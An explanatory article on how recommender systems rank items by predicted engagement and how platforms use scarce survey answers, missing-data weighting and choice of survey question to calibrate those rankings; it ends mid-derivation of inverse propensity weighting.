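# Calibrating Recommender Systems with Sparse User Surveys

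## How recommenders rank items and why surveys are scarce

A recommender system selects and ranks items for a particular person from far more than anyone could look through. Video sites, social feeds, shops and streaming services all use one. These systems learn almost entirely from behaviour, such as what people clicked, how long they watched and whether they came back the next day. Platforms also occasionally ask people a question, such as whether a video was any good, in a small box below the video. A few people answer and most scroll past. Calibrating a recommender with surveys means using those few answers to correct what the system infers from behaviour.

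### One request, from retrieval to list

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code and a description for its "For You" feed (X, 2026). When someone opens the feed, the system loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates: recent posts from those accounts, plus posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, which a retrieval model selects because their numerical representations are close to the person's own. Filters remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the person has already seen and anything by a blocked author. A ranking model, which is a neural network, then estimates how likely the person is to take various actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it or lingering on it. The description, last updated in May 2026, lists fifteen such actions. Four are negative: marking a post "not interested",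 muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

The system then has to turn many predictions into one order. Write $p_k(u,i)$ for the predicted probability that user $u$ performs behaviour $k$ on item $i$, and $w_k$ for the weight the platform gives that behaviour. The ranking score is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

and the items with the highest scores go to the top of the list. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

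Most large platforms do something close to this. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for big video systems: a short list of candidates, predictions of behaviour, one combined score, then a re-ranking step for goals such as variety. It names Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou as combining predictions with a hand-designed formula. Pinterest's version, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), is exactly the sum above, with weights tuned to "business need". According to *OneRank* (2026), the shopping platform Shopee scores up to 4,096 candidates per request and multiplies some predictions before adding, for instance multiplying the chance of a click by the chance of a purchase and the price. Some recent designs merge retrieval and ranking into a single model, but one of them, *Gryphon-v2* (2026), still combines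 the separate predictions with fixed weights.

Those weights strongly affect the ranking. X released its own in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose (the probabilities here are invented) that the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Post A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.06. Post B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.12, so B goes first, although the person is less than half as likely to like it. The weight for reports is large, but it multiplies a tiny probability, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a report lowers the score by only about 0.023. The total is then adjusted further. For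 example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score.

The system logs whatever the person then does, including nothing, and uses the log to train the next model, which requires no survey answers. *DRanker* (2026) reports that Disney+ retrains its homepage ranker frequently during the week, on hundreds of millions of samples drawn from several months of viewing.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

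Engagement is what users do with items, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting and sharing. Every view produces some engagement within seconds, whether or not the viewer meant to express an opinion. Engagement is also personal, since it records how a particular viewer responded to a particular item, which an editor's rating cannot do.

In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X's feed, says platforms rank by engagement because engagement is easy to measure. Cunningham (2023) gives a different reason in *Ranking by Engagement*, which is that ranking this way raises retention, meaning whether, or how often, users come back. On that account, engagement is a means to retention, and a company that had to choose would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users.

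The evidence for this comes from A/B tests, in which a platform gives a changed system to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. Because the choice is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. Several platforms have run such tests with feeds that show posts roughly in order of time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results, following a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Meta switched some users to a semi-chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. For retention itself, Cunningham estimates that engagement-ranked feeds lead to between 1% and 9% more daily active users.

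The ranked feeds beat the chronological ones in these tests, but it is unclear how much of the advantage came from predicted engagement alone. The ranked feeds also used many other terms, such as penalties for spam, and the chronological feeds kept some quality filters.

The length of a test also matters. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, and run comparisons of six to twelve months against a group that never received the new features. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active on most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test would presumably have favoured the worse feed. Cunningham and colleagues report no agreed way to choose the weights $w_k$ directly for long-run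 retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and estimates from ordinary logs mix the effect of the ranking with differences between the users.

### Equal watch time, unequal satisfaction

Retention is closer than clicks to what a company wants, but it is still a measure of behaviour, which can miss what users think of an item. For example, a hypothetical viewer, Priya, watches six minutes of each of two eight-minute videos. The first explains how to fix a dripping tap, and she closes the app once she has learned what she needs and fixes the tap. The second promises to reveal why a famous actor disappeared but keeps postponing the answer, and she gives up in irritation. Both log entries show 360 seconds watched, or 75% of the video, with no like or comment. If asked to rate the videos from one to five, she would give the first a five and the second a one. The log entries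 give a ranker trained on watch time no basis for preferring either video, and data from ten thousand more viewers like Priya would not change that.

Real data show a similar but less stark pattern. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) examined more than two million interactions on a commercial platform for which Google had a survey rating from one to five. Higher ratings went with a higher median completion ratio (the share of the item that the user got through), so watching is informative about satisfaction. But interactions with the same completion ratio had widely differing ratings. Watch time is a proxy signal, a measurement that is frequent and easy to collect and stands in for the outcome one cares about. Here the proxy is informative but far from sufficient, so even a few direct survey answers are worth having.

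### How few answers there are

Platforms use two kinds of survey. In an item-level survey, they ask about one item the user has just seen, with a question such as "is this item worth your time?" In a user-level survey, they ask about experience or wellbeing over a longer period. For example, YouTube asks people to rate their experience today, and Meta asks whether they have encountered bullying in the past seven days. User-level answers can help judge a whole system in an A/B test, but they can't show which of several hundred posts made someone's week worse, so the item-level answers are the useful ones for training a ranker.

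One advantage of surveys over likes and comments is that the platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which items, whereas a small share of users produces most of the engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using item-level surveys.

The trouble is quantity. At Kuaishou, about 0.5% of video views come with a questionnaire, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Multiplying the two gives

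$$0.005 \times 0.02 = 0.0001$$

or fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. A billion views therefore produce a billion watch times, five million questionnaires and under 100,000 answers.

At Kuaishou's average rates, someone who watches 200 videos a day sees one questionnaire a day and answers at most one every fifty days. A video with 10,000 views gets, on average, less than one answer. Estimating a single video's share of satisfied viewers to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes up to 385 answers, or nearly four million views.

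Google's figures are similar. Christakopoulou and colleagues report a response rate of around 2%, and roughly one satisfaction answer for every few thousand engagement signals. They say answers are scarce because asking about every item would disrupt the experience, and because people come to these platforms to watch or read and have little interest in giving feedback.

A platform can't control the response rate. It could send more questionnaires, but that would annoy people. If Kuaishou attached one to every view, the response rate would very likely drop, and even if it stayed at 2%, about 98% of views would still have no answer.

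### The problem stated formally

Let $s$ be a user and their situation, $a$ the item they see, and $x$ everything they do with it. Let $y$ be the answer they would give if surveyed, and let $o$ be 1 if the platform has that answer and 0 otherwise. The log contains $s$, $a$ and $x$ for every view, but $y$ only when $o=1$, which has a probability below $10^{-4}$ at Kuaishou.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of showing each item in each situation. The aim is a policy that makes the answers as good as possible on average:

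$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,y(s,a)\,\big]$$

The average is taken over all views. Every view has the dense proxy $x$, but 9,999 in 10,000 have no survey answer and so no outcome $y$. The same difficulty arises in the version used by Christakopoulou and colleagues, where the policy maximises a sum of rewards over a user's whole sequence of visits and later rewards count for less.

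A system that maximises behaviour alone has ample data, but it optimises for the wrong target and will treat Priya's two videos alike. Learning only from views with survey answers corrects the target but leaves hardly any data. Combining both kinds of data in one model does not solve the problem either because, as Li and colleagues point out, the behavioural data easily overwhelm the few answers in ordinary training. The better approach is to study how $x$ relates to $y$ on the views where both are visible, and apply that relation to the rest.

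Dario Amodei and colleagues described the same structure, for AI systems in general, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. Their example is a cleaning robot whose true reward is a person's detailed evaluation of the room. Detailed evaluations take a lot of effort, so the robot might learn that the question "is the room clean?" predicts them well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as good. Amodei and colleagues single out finding proxies that predict the reward, and learning when those proxies are valid, as an important subtask. For a recommender, that means learning when a minute of watching is a sign of satisfaction.

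The parallel is close, though survey answers are much rarer. The paper proposes a first experiment that shows the reward on a random 10% of episodes, and the share of Kuaishou views with a survey answer is at least a thousand times smaller. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a follow-up, formalises a harder variant in which the reward is available in some settings and absent in others. Recommenders face a version of this problem too, since many videos and users have no survey answers.

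### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two easily confused senses in this field. Calibrating a proxy means adjusting it, or its weight in the ranking score, so that it agrees with survey outcomes. Probability calibration means that a model's predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of the items that the model gives a 70% chance of satisfying the user, about 70% do.

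A model can have excellent probability calibration and still serve users badly. Suppose it predicts clicks, and people click on exactly 30% of the headlines to which it assigns a 30% chance. Its probabilities are correct, but misleading headlines may still rank highest because clicks are a poor measure of how well a headline serves users. Probability calibration also doesn't make a model useful for ranking. If 70% of all views satisfy users, a model that assigns 70% to every item is calibrated but provides no basis for ranking one item above another.

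The weighted sum nonetheless depends on calibration. If a model overstates every reply probability by a factor of two, this has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight on replies, from 5 to 10 in X's case, even though nobody chose to change it. This is a good reason for feeds to combine calibrated predictions, as *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) describes.

Calibrating a proxy starts with asking whether its weight was right in the first place, which requires a measurement from outside the behavioural log, such as survey answers. These answers serve as ground truth, the reference for checking the proxy, even though they can be wrong about a person's welfare. Platforms need to repeat the calibration because they change their ranking weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observes, and each change alters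 which items people see and so which behaviour the next model learns from.

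## What survey questions measure

The symbol $y$ stands for the answer a user would give if surveyed, but people's answers about the same video depend on the question. Each question therefore defines a different target, and a platform has to decide what to ask before it can calibrate anything. The main candidates are current satisfaction, match with the user's interests, whether the video was worth the time, intention to return, and wellbeing over weeks.

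Take Priya again, the hypothetical viewer who watched six minutes of a video about fixing a tap and six minutes of one about an actor who disappeared. Suppose that plumbing bores her, and that she watches celebrity gossip most evenings and often wishes she hadn't. She might answer like this:

| Target | Tap video | Actor video |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction now (stars out of five) | 5 | 1 |
| Match with interests | Not at all | A lot |
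| Worth of time | Completely | Barely |
| Intention to return for more like it | Unlikely | Likely |
| Wellbeing over the past month | No separate answer | No separate answer |

A ranker trained on her stars or her answers to the worth-of-time question would show her the tap video first, while one trained on her answers to the interest question or the return question would show her the actor first. The platform still wants the policy with the best average answers, but which policy that is depends on the question. Collecting ten times as many answers would make the estimate of one target more precise, but the platform still wouldn't know whether it had picked the right target.

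### Wording and scales

Questions that seem equivalent can get different answers. Participants in the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often saw large differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it "would make people angry". Survey researchers have long used the indirect form to avoid some kinds of bias, but it asks about other people rather than the user.

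The response scale also affects what a survey measures. Several participants said it is hard to get anything other than a four or a five on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate videos somewhat worth watching from those well worth watching. YouTube dealt with this in a 2018 survey by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that went up to "absolutely outstanding". A finer scale gets more information from each respondent, but fewer people finish the survey, according to *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026).

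Platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers agree best with something they already measure. Cunningham says this is how platforms arrive at questions as awkward as "is this good for the world?", whose answers agree with a company's internal measures of quality and sensitive content. But in Cunningham's experience, answers to most such questions correlate strongly with engagement and often negatively with objective measures of quality, and people often call misinformation "informative". The workshop paper reports the opposite, that item-level answers usually correlate with higher quality. Selection may explain part of the disagreement, since platforms may keep only the wordings whose answers match their quality scores. Facebook also found, in a 15-day test in 2020, that ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation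 by 12%.

### Meta's question about coming back

*Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, is the most detailed public comparison of survey questions. It compares three questions on a feed of recommended videos. Two were already familiar, and the new one, also called Retentive Relevance, asks users to predict their own behaviour.

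| Name | Question | Scale | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely or unlikely the user is "to return" to the platform "to view more posts like this" | Very unlikely to very likely | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Not at all to a great deal | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | Not at all to completely | 76,263 |

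The new question is based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory that people's intentions strongly predict what they do. Before the launch, the researchers had eight people in the United States think aloud while answering the questions. Seven consistently distinguished the return question from the other two.

Meta ran the three surveys separately but under the same conditions, in 18 countries, in December 2024 and January 2025. The question appeared at random positions in the feed, right after a video the person had either watched or skipped, with a playable thumbnail above it. A survey shown only after finished videos would mostly collect opinions about things people already liked. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

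Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) first tested convergent validity, which means that measures of related things should correlate. They averaged each user's answers within a content category, such as fashion, and correlated the averages across questions. The return question correlated at 0.63 with Worth Your Time (confidence interval 0.61–0.65) and at 0.58 with Interest Matching (0.56–0.60). These intervals come from the published version, which corrects preprint intervals that didn't contain the correlations. Squaring the correlations gives the shared variance, about 40% and 34%. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers, so single answers probably agree less.

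Discriminant validity requires that measures of different things not correlate too strongly. A common rule of thumb treats two measures as redundant if they correlate above 0.85, and the correlations between these survey questions are well below that. The pattern also depends on the content. For videos about motivation, learning and DIY, the return question correlated more strongly with Worth Your Time (0.69) than with Interest Matching (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with Interest Matching (0.65 against 0.51). So people seem to forecast their return partly from usefulness for the first group of videos and partly from taste for the second.

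The return question also shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement signals. Its mutual information with each signal, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was under 0.15. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that the question adds something that behaviour alone doesn't fully capture. That is plausible, but low mutual information is weak evidence on its own, because random answers would share no information with engagement either. The researchers acknowledge in the published paper that part of the gap reflects the difference between surveys and behavioural logs as ways of measuring.

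### Predicting who returns the next day

Predictive validity, a measure's ability to forecast a later outcome, can rule out the possibility that users are tapping survey answers at random. The outcome here was whether the user came back the next day and watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the user's engagement over the past 28 days, same-day activity, interactions with the video and demographics, along with the video's features. They then added the answer to one survey question and checked how much the prediction improved on users the model hadn't seen.

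The results below show accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions, and AUC. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random user who returned than to a random user who didn't, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. "Low-signal" users are those with little engagement history.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal | AUC, low-signal |
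|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With return question | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. Its effect of five percentage points is large for one answer about one video, given how much data the model already had on each user. Among low-signal users, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

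It is less clear how useful this is to a ranker. An answer can predict return because it reflects the video or because it reflects the person. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say "very likely" after almost any video. The 28 days of history should remove much of this effect, but they don't capture plans only the user knows, such as a decision to delete the app. A ranker has to identify which videos make the same person more likely to return, and the next-day test doesn't separate that effect from differences between people.

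It is also unsurprising that a question about returning predicts returning better than questions about other things do. Predictive validity depends on the outcome being predicted, so Worth Your Time might have done best if the researchers had tried to predict whether users would regret the session a week later. The test shows that the return question is the best of the three at forecasting next-day return, but it does not show which question best measures what a video is worth to the person watching it.

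### The ranking rule and the A/B test

Bakhshi and colleagues went on to use the question in ranking. They trained a simple model to predict $\hat p$, the probability that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely" about a given video. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. The prediction then adjusts the existing ranking score:

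$$\text{score}_{\text{final}}=\text{score}_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\hat p>0.76]-\beta\,(0.38-\hat p)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat p<0.38]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the boost and the demotion. As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.5$ and every video starts with a score of 1. Videos with $\hat p=0.80$ and $\hat p=0.95$ both rise to 1.05, because the boost is flat. A video with $\hat p=0.60$ keeps its score, one with $\hat p=0.30$ falls to 0.96, and one with $\hat p=0.10$ falls to 0.86.

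The researchers chose the thresholds based on how often the model is right. Above 0.76, about 80% of the videos would get a positive answer. Below 0.38, only about 60% would get a negative one, so the rule demotes a fair number of videos that users would have been happy to see more of. The demotion starts at zero at the threshold and grows as $\hat p$ falls, so borderline mistakes have little effect.

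In a 14-day A/B test, the new rule changed sessions per user, the study's measure of retention, by +0.030 ± 0.026. The like rate rose by 0.169 ± 0.100 and the skip rate fell by 0.188 ± 0.085. Complaints fell by more, with negative feedback down 1.527 ± 0.095, reported content down 1.36 ± 0.11 and "not interested" clicks down 2.6 ± 1.3. The paper labels these figures as percentage changes in one place and as percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so a percentage change makes more sense, and +0.030% would mean three extra sessions for every 10,000. That is a very small effect, and its interval, from 0.004 to 0.056, only just excludes zero. The results table lists only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which other measures were tested.

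The fall in complaints is the best evidence that the rule did users some good, but the model that predicts survey answers also uses past negative feedback. A rule that demoted videos likely to draw complaints would presumably have reduced complaints without any survey, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the return question. The reported outcomes also include no survey answers, so we don't know whether users who got the new ranking found their videos more worth their time.

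The test also didn't compare the return question with the other two as ranking signals. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), ranking with predicted answers to the interest question also raised retention, even though that question had added nothing significant to the next-day prediction. A question that fails the offline test can evidently still be useful in a ranker.

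### Return as evidence of value

Platforms ultimately want retention, so choosing a survey question because it predicts whether users return risks building the platform's goal into the measure that is supposed to check it. Whether this is a problem depends on how reliably returning indicates value to users.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the workshop paper, argues that return visits are a sign of value. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, he says that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably "getting something out of it". Xu, Chung and colleagues at Google (2022) make a more modest claim in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. They treat revisiting the platform as one aspect of a good long-term experience and say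 that how to define the whole is still an open research question.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) give a reason to trust return visits more than clicks. They assume that a session driven by impulse makes another visit more likely for a short while, whereas the effect of a useful session fades slowly. If so, a platform can tell the two apart by when people come back, and can rank content by usefulness. They show that this works in their mathematical model and on synthetic data. They concede that impulse alone can keep someone returning if the platform always serves tempting content, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model.

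This argument counts against the test Meta used. If impulse has its strongest effect soon after a session, next-day return is a worse sign of value than return a month or a year later. Priya, for example, may well return the next day on impulse to see more about the actor.

People may return to a platform out of habit or poor self-control rather than satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), point out that longer sessions mean happier users only if impulse plays no part in the decision to continue. The same doubt applies to repeated visits, and asking people to predict their own behaviour doesn't remove it. A smoker can accurately say that they are very likely to buy cigarettes tomorrow, which helps the shop forecast sales but doesn't show whether the smoker is glad to smoke. People also return to a platform because their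 friends or customers are there, so their return is weak evidence of the quality of any video.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences. It says that engagement alone isn't enough to establish this value, and that evidence has to come from desires users express explicitly. By this standard, a platform is failing if meaningful numbers of its users regret their time there or report a loss of self-control. The institute suggests that outside surveys of regret could check this.

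The return question falls between these positions because the user's answer is an explicit statement, which the institute's standard favours, but it states an expectation rather than a wish. In the interview with Hendrix, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, similarly distinguishes what people want from what they "want to want". A question such as "would you like to see more posts like this?" is closer to asking what people want to want, and Cunningham reports that Facebook's use of that prompt apparently raised both retention and many objective measures of quality. Platforms can therefore improve retention without asking users to forecast their behaviour.

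Users' continued return over years is imperfect evidence that they value a platform, and a stated intention to return that predicts next-day return is much weaker evidence. A platform could narrow the disagreement by asking the same users about both return and regret, then following them for a year. If users who answer "very likely" to the return question also report little regret, the question is safer to use than its critics fear.

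In the published version of their paper, Bakhshi and colleagues write that next-day predictions and a 14-day experiment "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". The preprint had presented the measure as capturing long-term intentions, and the paper's subtitle still refers to "long-term user value". The caution is justified, because when Facebook removed quality terms, the effect on activity looked positive after a month and negative after two years.

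### Momentary and remembered judgements

All of these questions ask for a judgement after the fact, even if only by a few seconds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, from remembered utility, which is the rating a person gives afterwards. Total utility adds up or otherwise combines the moments, and decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* notes that researchers get remembered utility from a survey after the event, but have to compute total utility from a series of moments. In a recommender, clicks and return visits reflect decision utility, and surveys capture remembered utility. Platforms hardly ever measure experienced utility.

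Remembered utility can differ systematically from what people felt during an experience. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 experiment in which people moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment while watching short film clips, then rated each clip as a whole. The best predictor of the overall rating was a weighted average of the most extreme moment and the final moments, a pattern now known as the peak-end rule. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* explains that the length of an experience has a limited effect on its later rating.

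In the best-known demonstration, described in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. They later repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful for most of them, but less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one, which involved more total pain but ended less painfully.

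The same arithmetic applies to pleasant sessions. Suppose Priya watches four one-minute videos and rates her enjoyment of each at 4 points, for a total of 16. On another evening she watches the same four and then three weaker ones that she rates at 1 point each. The total rises to 19, but the average of the peak and the end drops from 4 to 2.5. She therefore remembers the first evening as better, even though the second has the higher sum of item ratings.

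The peak-end rule has limits that matter for feeds. The evidence for it comes mostly from intense episodes, such as pain, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews weaker evidence from everyday life. When researchers asked people in three national samples to reconstruct a day, their average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how they rated the day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. In another study, the influence of peaks and ends weakened between three and seven weeks after the event, and people relied more on general knowledge about that kind of event. A question about the past month may therefore partly measure what someone thinks of social media in general.

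A later judgement can differ from the moment-by-moment feeling without being an error. The tap video was dull to watch but useful afterwards, and Priya can only account for its usefulness by looking back. The suspense about the actor may have been quite enjoyable for five minutes. Better survey design can't settle whether a platform should serve the feeling or the judgement, because that is a question about values.

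### Why item answers need not add up to wellbeing

Suppose that a platform had perfect answers about every video. It still couldn't add them up to find out how its users are doing, partly because watching takes time that people could have spent on something else. If $v_i$ is the value of video $i$ and $c_i$ is the value of what the user would otherwise have done, the net benefit of $n$ videos is at best

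$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i-c_i)$$

Suppose Priya rates every video at 3. On the bus, the alternative is staring out of the window, worth 1, so each video leaves her 2 points better off. At one in the morning, the alternative is sleep, worth 5, so each video leaves her 2 points worse off. If she watches 20 videos on the bus and 40 at night, the total is $20\times2-40\times2=-40$, although her average rating is still 3. "Was this video worth your time?" at least prompts her to subtract the value of the alternative, which questions about interests and return do not. But one more minute of lost sleep is easy to ignore, and the workshop participants found that the question sets a low bar.

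The sum also assumes that each video's value is independent of the others, which is often false. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of them. A survey about any one video could miss the harm. Bakhshi and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own survey, whose question covers a single recommendation and not the rest of the session.

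Some experiences that matter, such as being bullied in private messages or feeling that an evening was wasted, aren't tied to any recommended item. They will show up only if the platform asks about the user's experience as a whole. These user-level surveys can also catch experiences that automatic classifiers miss. For example, whether a message is harassment can depend on who sent it and what else is happening in the recipient's life.

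### Asking about a week instead of a video

User-level answers are harder to get. If someone watches 200 videos a day, a platform has 1,400 chances a week to ask about a video but only one to ask about the whole week. The weekly question also takes more thought, because the user has to recall and summarise many experiences instead of judging the video on the screen.

POPROX, a research platform that emails personalised selections of Associated Press articles to subscribers, has tried this on a small scale. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform works. The team had good reason to rely on surveys, because many subscribers read the headlines in the email and never click, so their behaviour reveals little about whether they are satisfied.

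POPROX sends readers a short survey every week, on a five-week cycle. The first four surveys rotate through questions about how readers perceive the newsletter, their experience of it and whether it meets their needs. Some of these questions cover the past week's newsletters and others cover a single issue. The fifth survey covers demographics and personal characteristics. To save readers' time, the team measures each concept with one question from an established scale. Even so, Higley and colleagues report "very low engagement" with the surveys and are considering incentives. The subscribers are unpaid volunteers who have agreed to take part in research, so they might be expected to answer more readily than users of a commercial app.

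Response rates depend heavily on the setting. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* cites averages of about 29% for online surveys and 13% for surveys in apps, both far above the 2% or less at Kuaishou. Longer questionnaires have lower response rates, which is a problem for measuring wellbeing because psychologists usually measure something so broad with several questions. A single question is more sensitive to its exact wording and to chance.

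Even platforms with plenty of user-level answers find them hard to use, because most ranking changes affect general satisfaction or wellbeing too little for an experiment to detect without a very large sample. Effects on narrower questions are easier to detect. An internal Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general measures of wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform's conclusion that "a narrow scope works". The platform could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but could hardly raise their overall wellbeing. Ranking could still affect wellbeing despite these null results, because harm can be concentrated in a small group, and people see similar content on other platforms that the experiment leaves unchanged.

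One platform at the workshop suggested asking about the last session when the user next opens the app, as a compromise. A session is short enough to remember and long enough for the answer to reflect the downside of watching forty videos at one in the morning. But only people who come back see the question, so the survey misses anyone who left because their last session was bad.

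## Correcting for who answers

Every survey misses some people, which distorts the results if their answers would have differed from the ones the platform received. The usual correction gives extra weight to answers from people who rarely answer. It works when the platform can explain who answers using its logs, but it can fail badly when people's opinion of a video affects whether they answer.

### Where answers go missing

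A video gets a survey answer only if the ranker shows it, the platform attaches a survey, and the user notices the survey and fills it in. Each step can favour some opinions over others.

Platforms control the first two steps. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it gets no opinions on videos that people skip immediately. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google sent surveys uniformly to all users, but each survey asked about an item the user had recently engaged with. Meta's survey about returning included skipped videos. A platform that picks views at random knows the probability of asking about each one and can correct for it exactly, but weighting cannot make up for views that had no chance of being picked.

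The last two steps depend on the user. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) distinguish "active" nonparticipants, who see an invitation and decline, from "passive" ones, who never see it. They studied a Norwegian survey about work during the pandemic, but feeds have both kinds too. Some users read the survey box and ignore it, others scroll past without seeing it, and the log records no answer in either case.

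Let $h$ stand for everything the platform has logged about a view: the user and situation $s$, the item $a$ and the behaviour $x$. The probability of getting an answer is then

$$p(h)=q(h)\,r(h)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the platform asks and $r$ is the response propensity, the probability that a user who is shown a survey answers it.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the resulting categories using a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone has recorded the surface each time, the readings are missing at random. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are missing not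 at random.

For surveys, with $o=1$ when the platform has the answer $y$, the definitions are:

- **Missing completely at random:** $P(o=1\mid h,y)$ is the same for every view.
- **Missing at random:** $P(o=1\mid h,y)=P(o=1\mid h)$. Some people may answer far more often than others, but among views with the same logged features, the answer makes no difference.
- **Missing not at random:** $P(o=1\mid h,y)$ still depends on $y$ after accounting for $h$.

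Which category applies depends partly on what the platform logs. Suppose people enjoy videos less late at night and also answer fewer surveys then. The platform can correct for this if it logs the time of day. Otherwise, the answers are missing not at random.

### Inverse propensity weighting

If a view had a 1-in-100 chance of producing an answer, an answer from it can stand in for 100 such views. Inverse propensity weighting therefore divides each answer by its probability of turning up. Over $N$ views, the estimate of average satisfaction is

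$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i\,y_i}{p(h_i)}$$

Views without an answer have $o_i=0$ and add nothing to the sum. To see why the estimate is right on average, take all views with the same features $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{o\,y}{p(h)}\;\middle|\;h\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[o\mid h]\;\mathbb{E}[y\mid h]}{p(h)}=\mathbb{E}[y\mid h]$$

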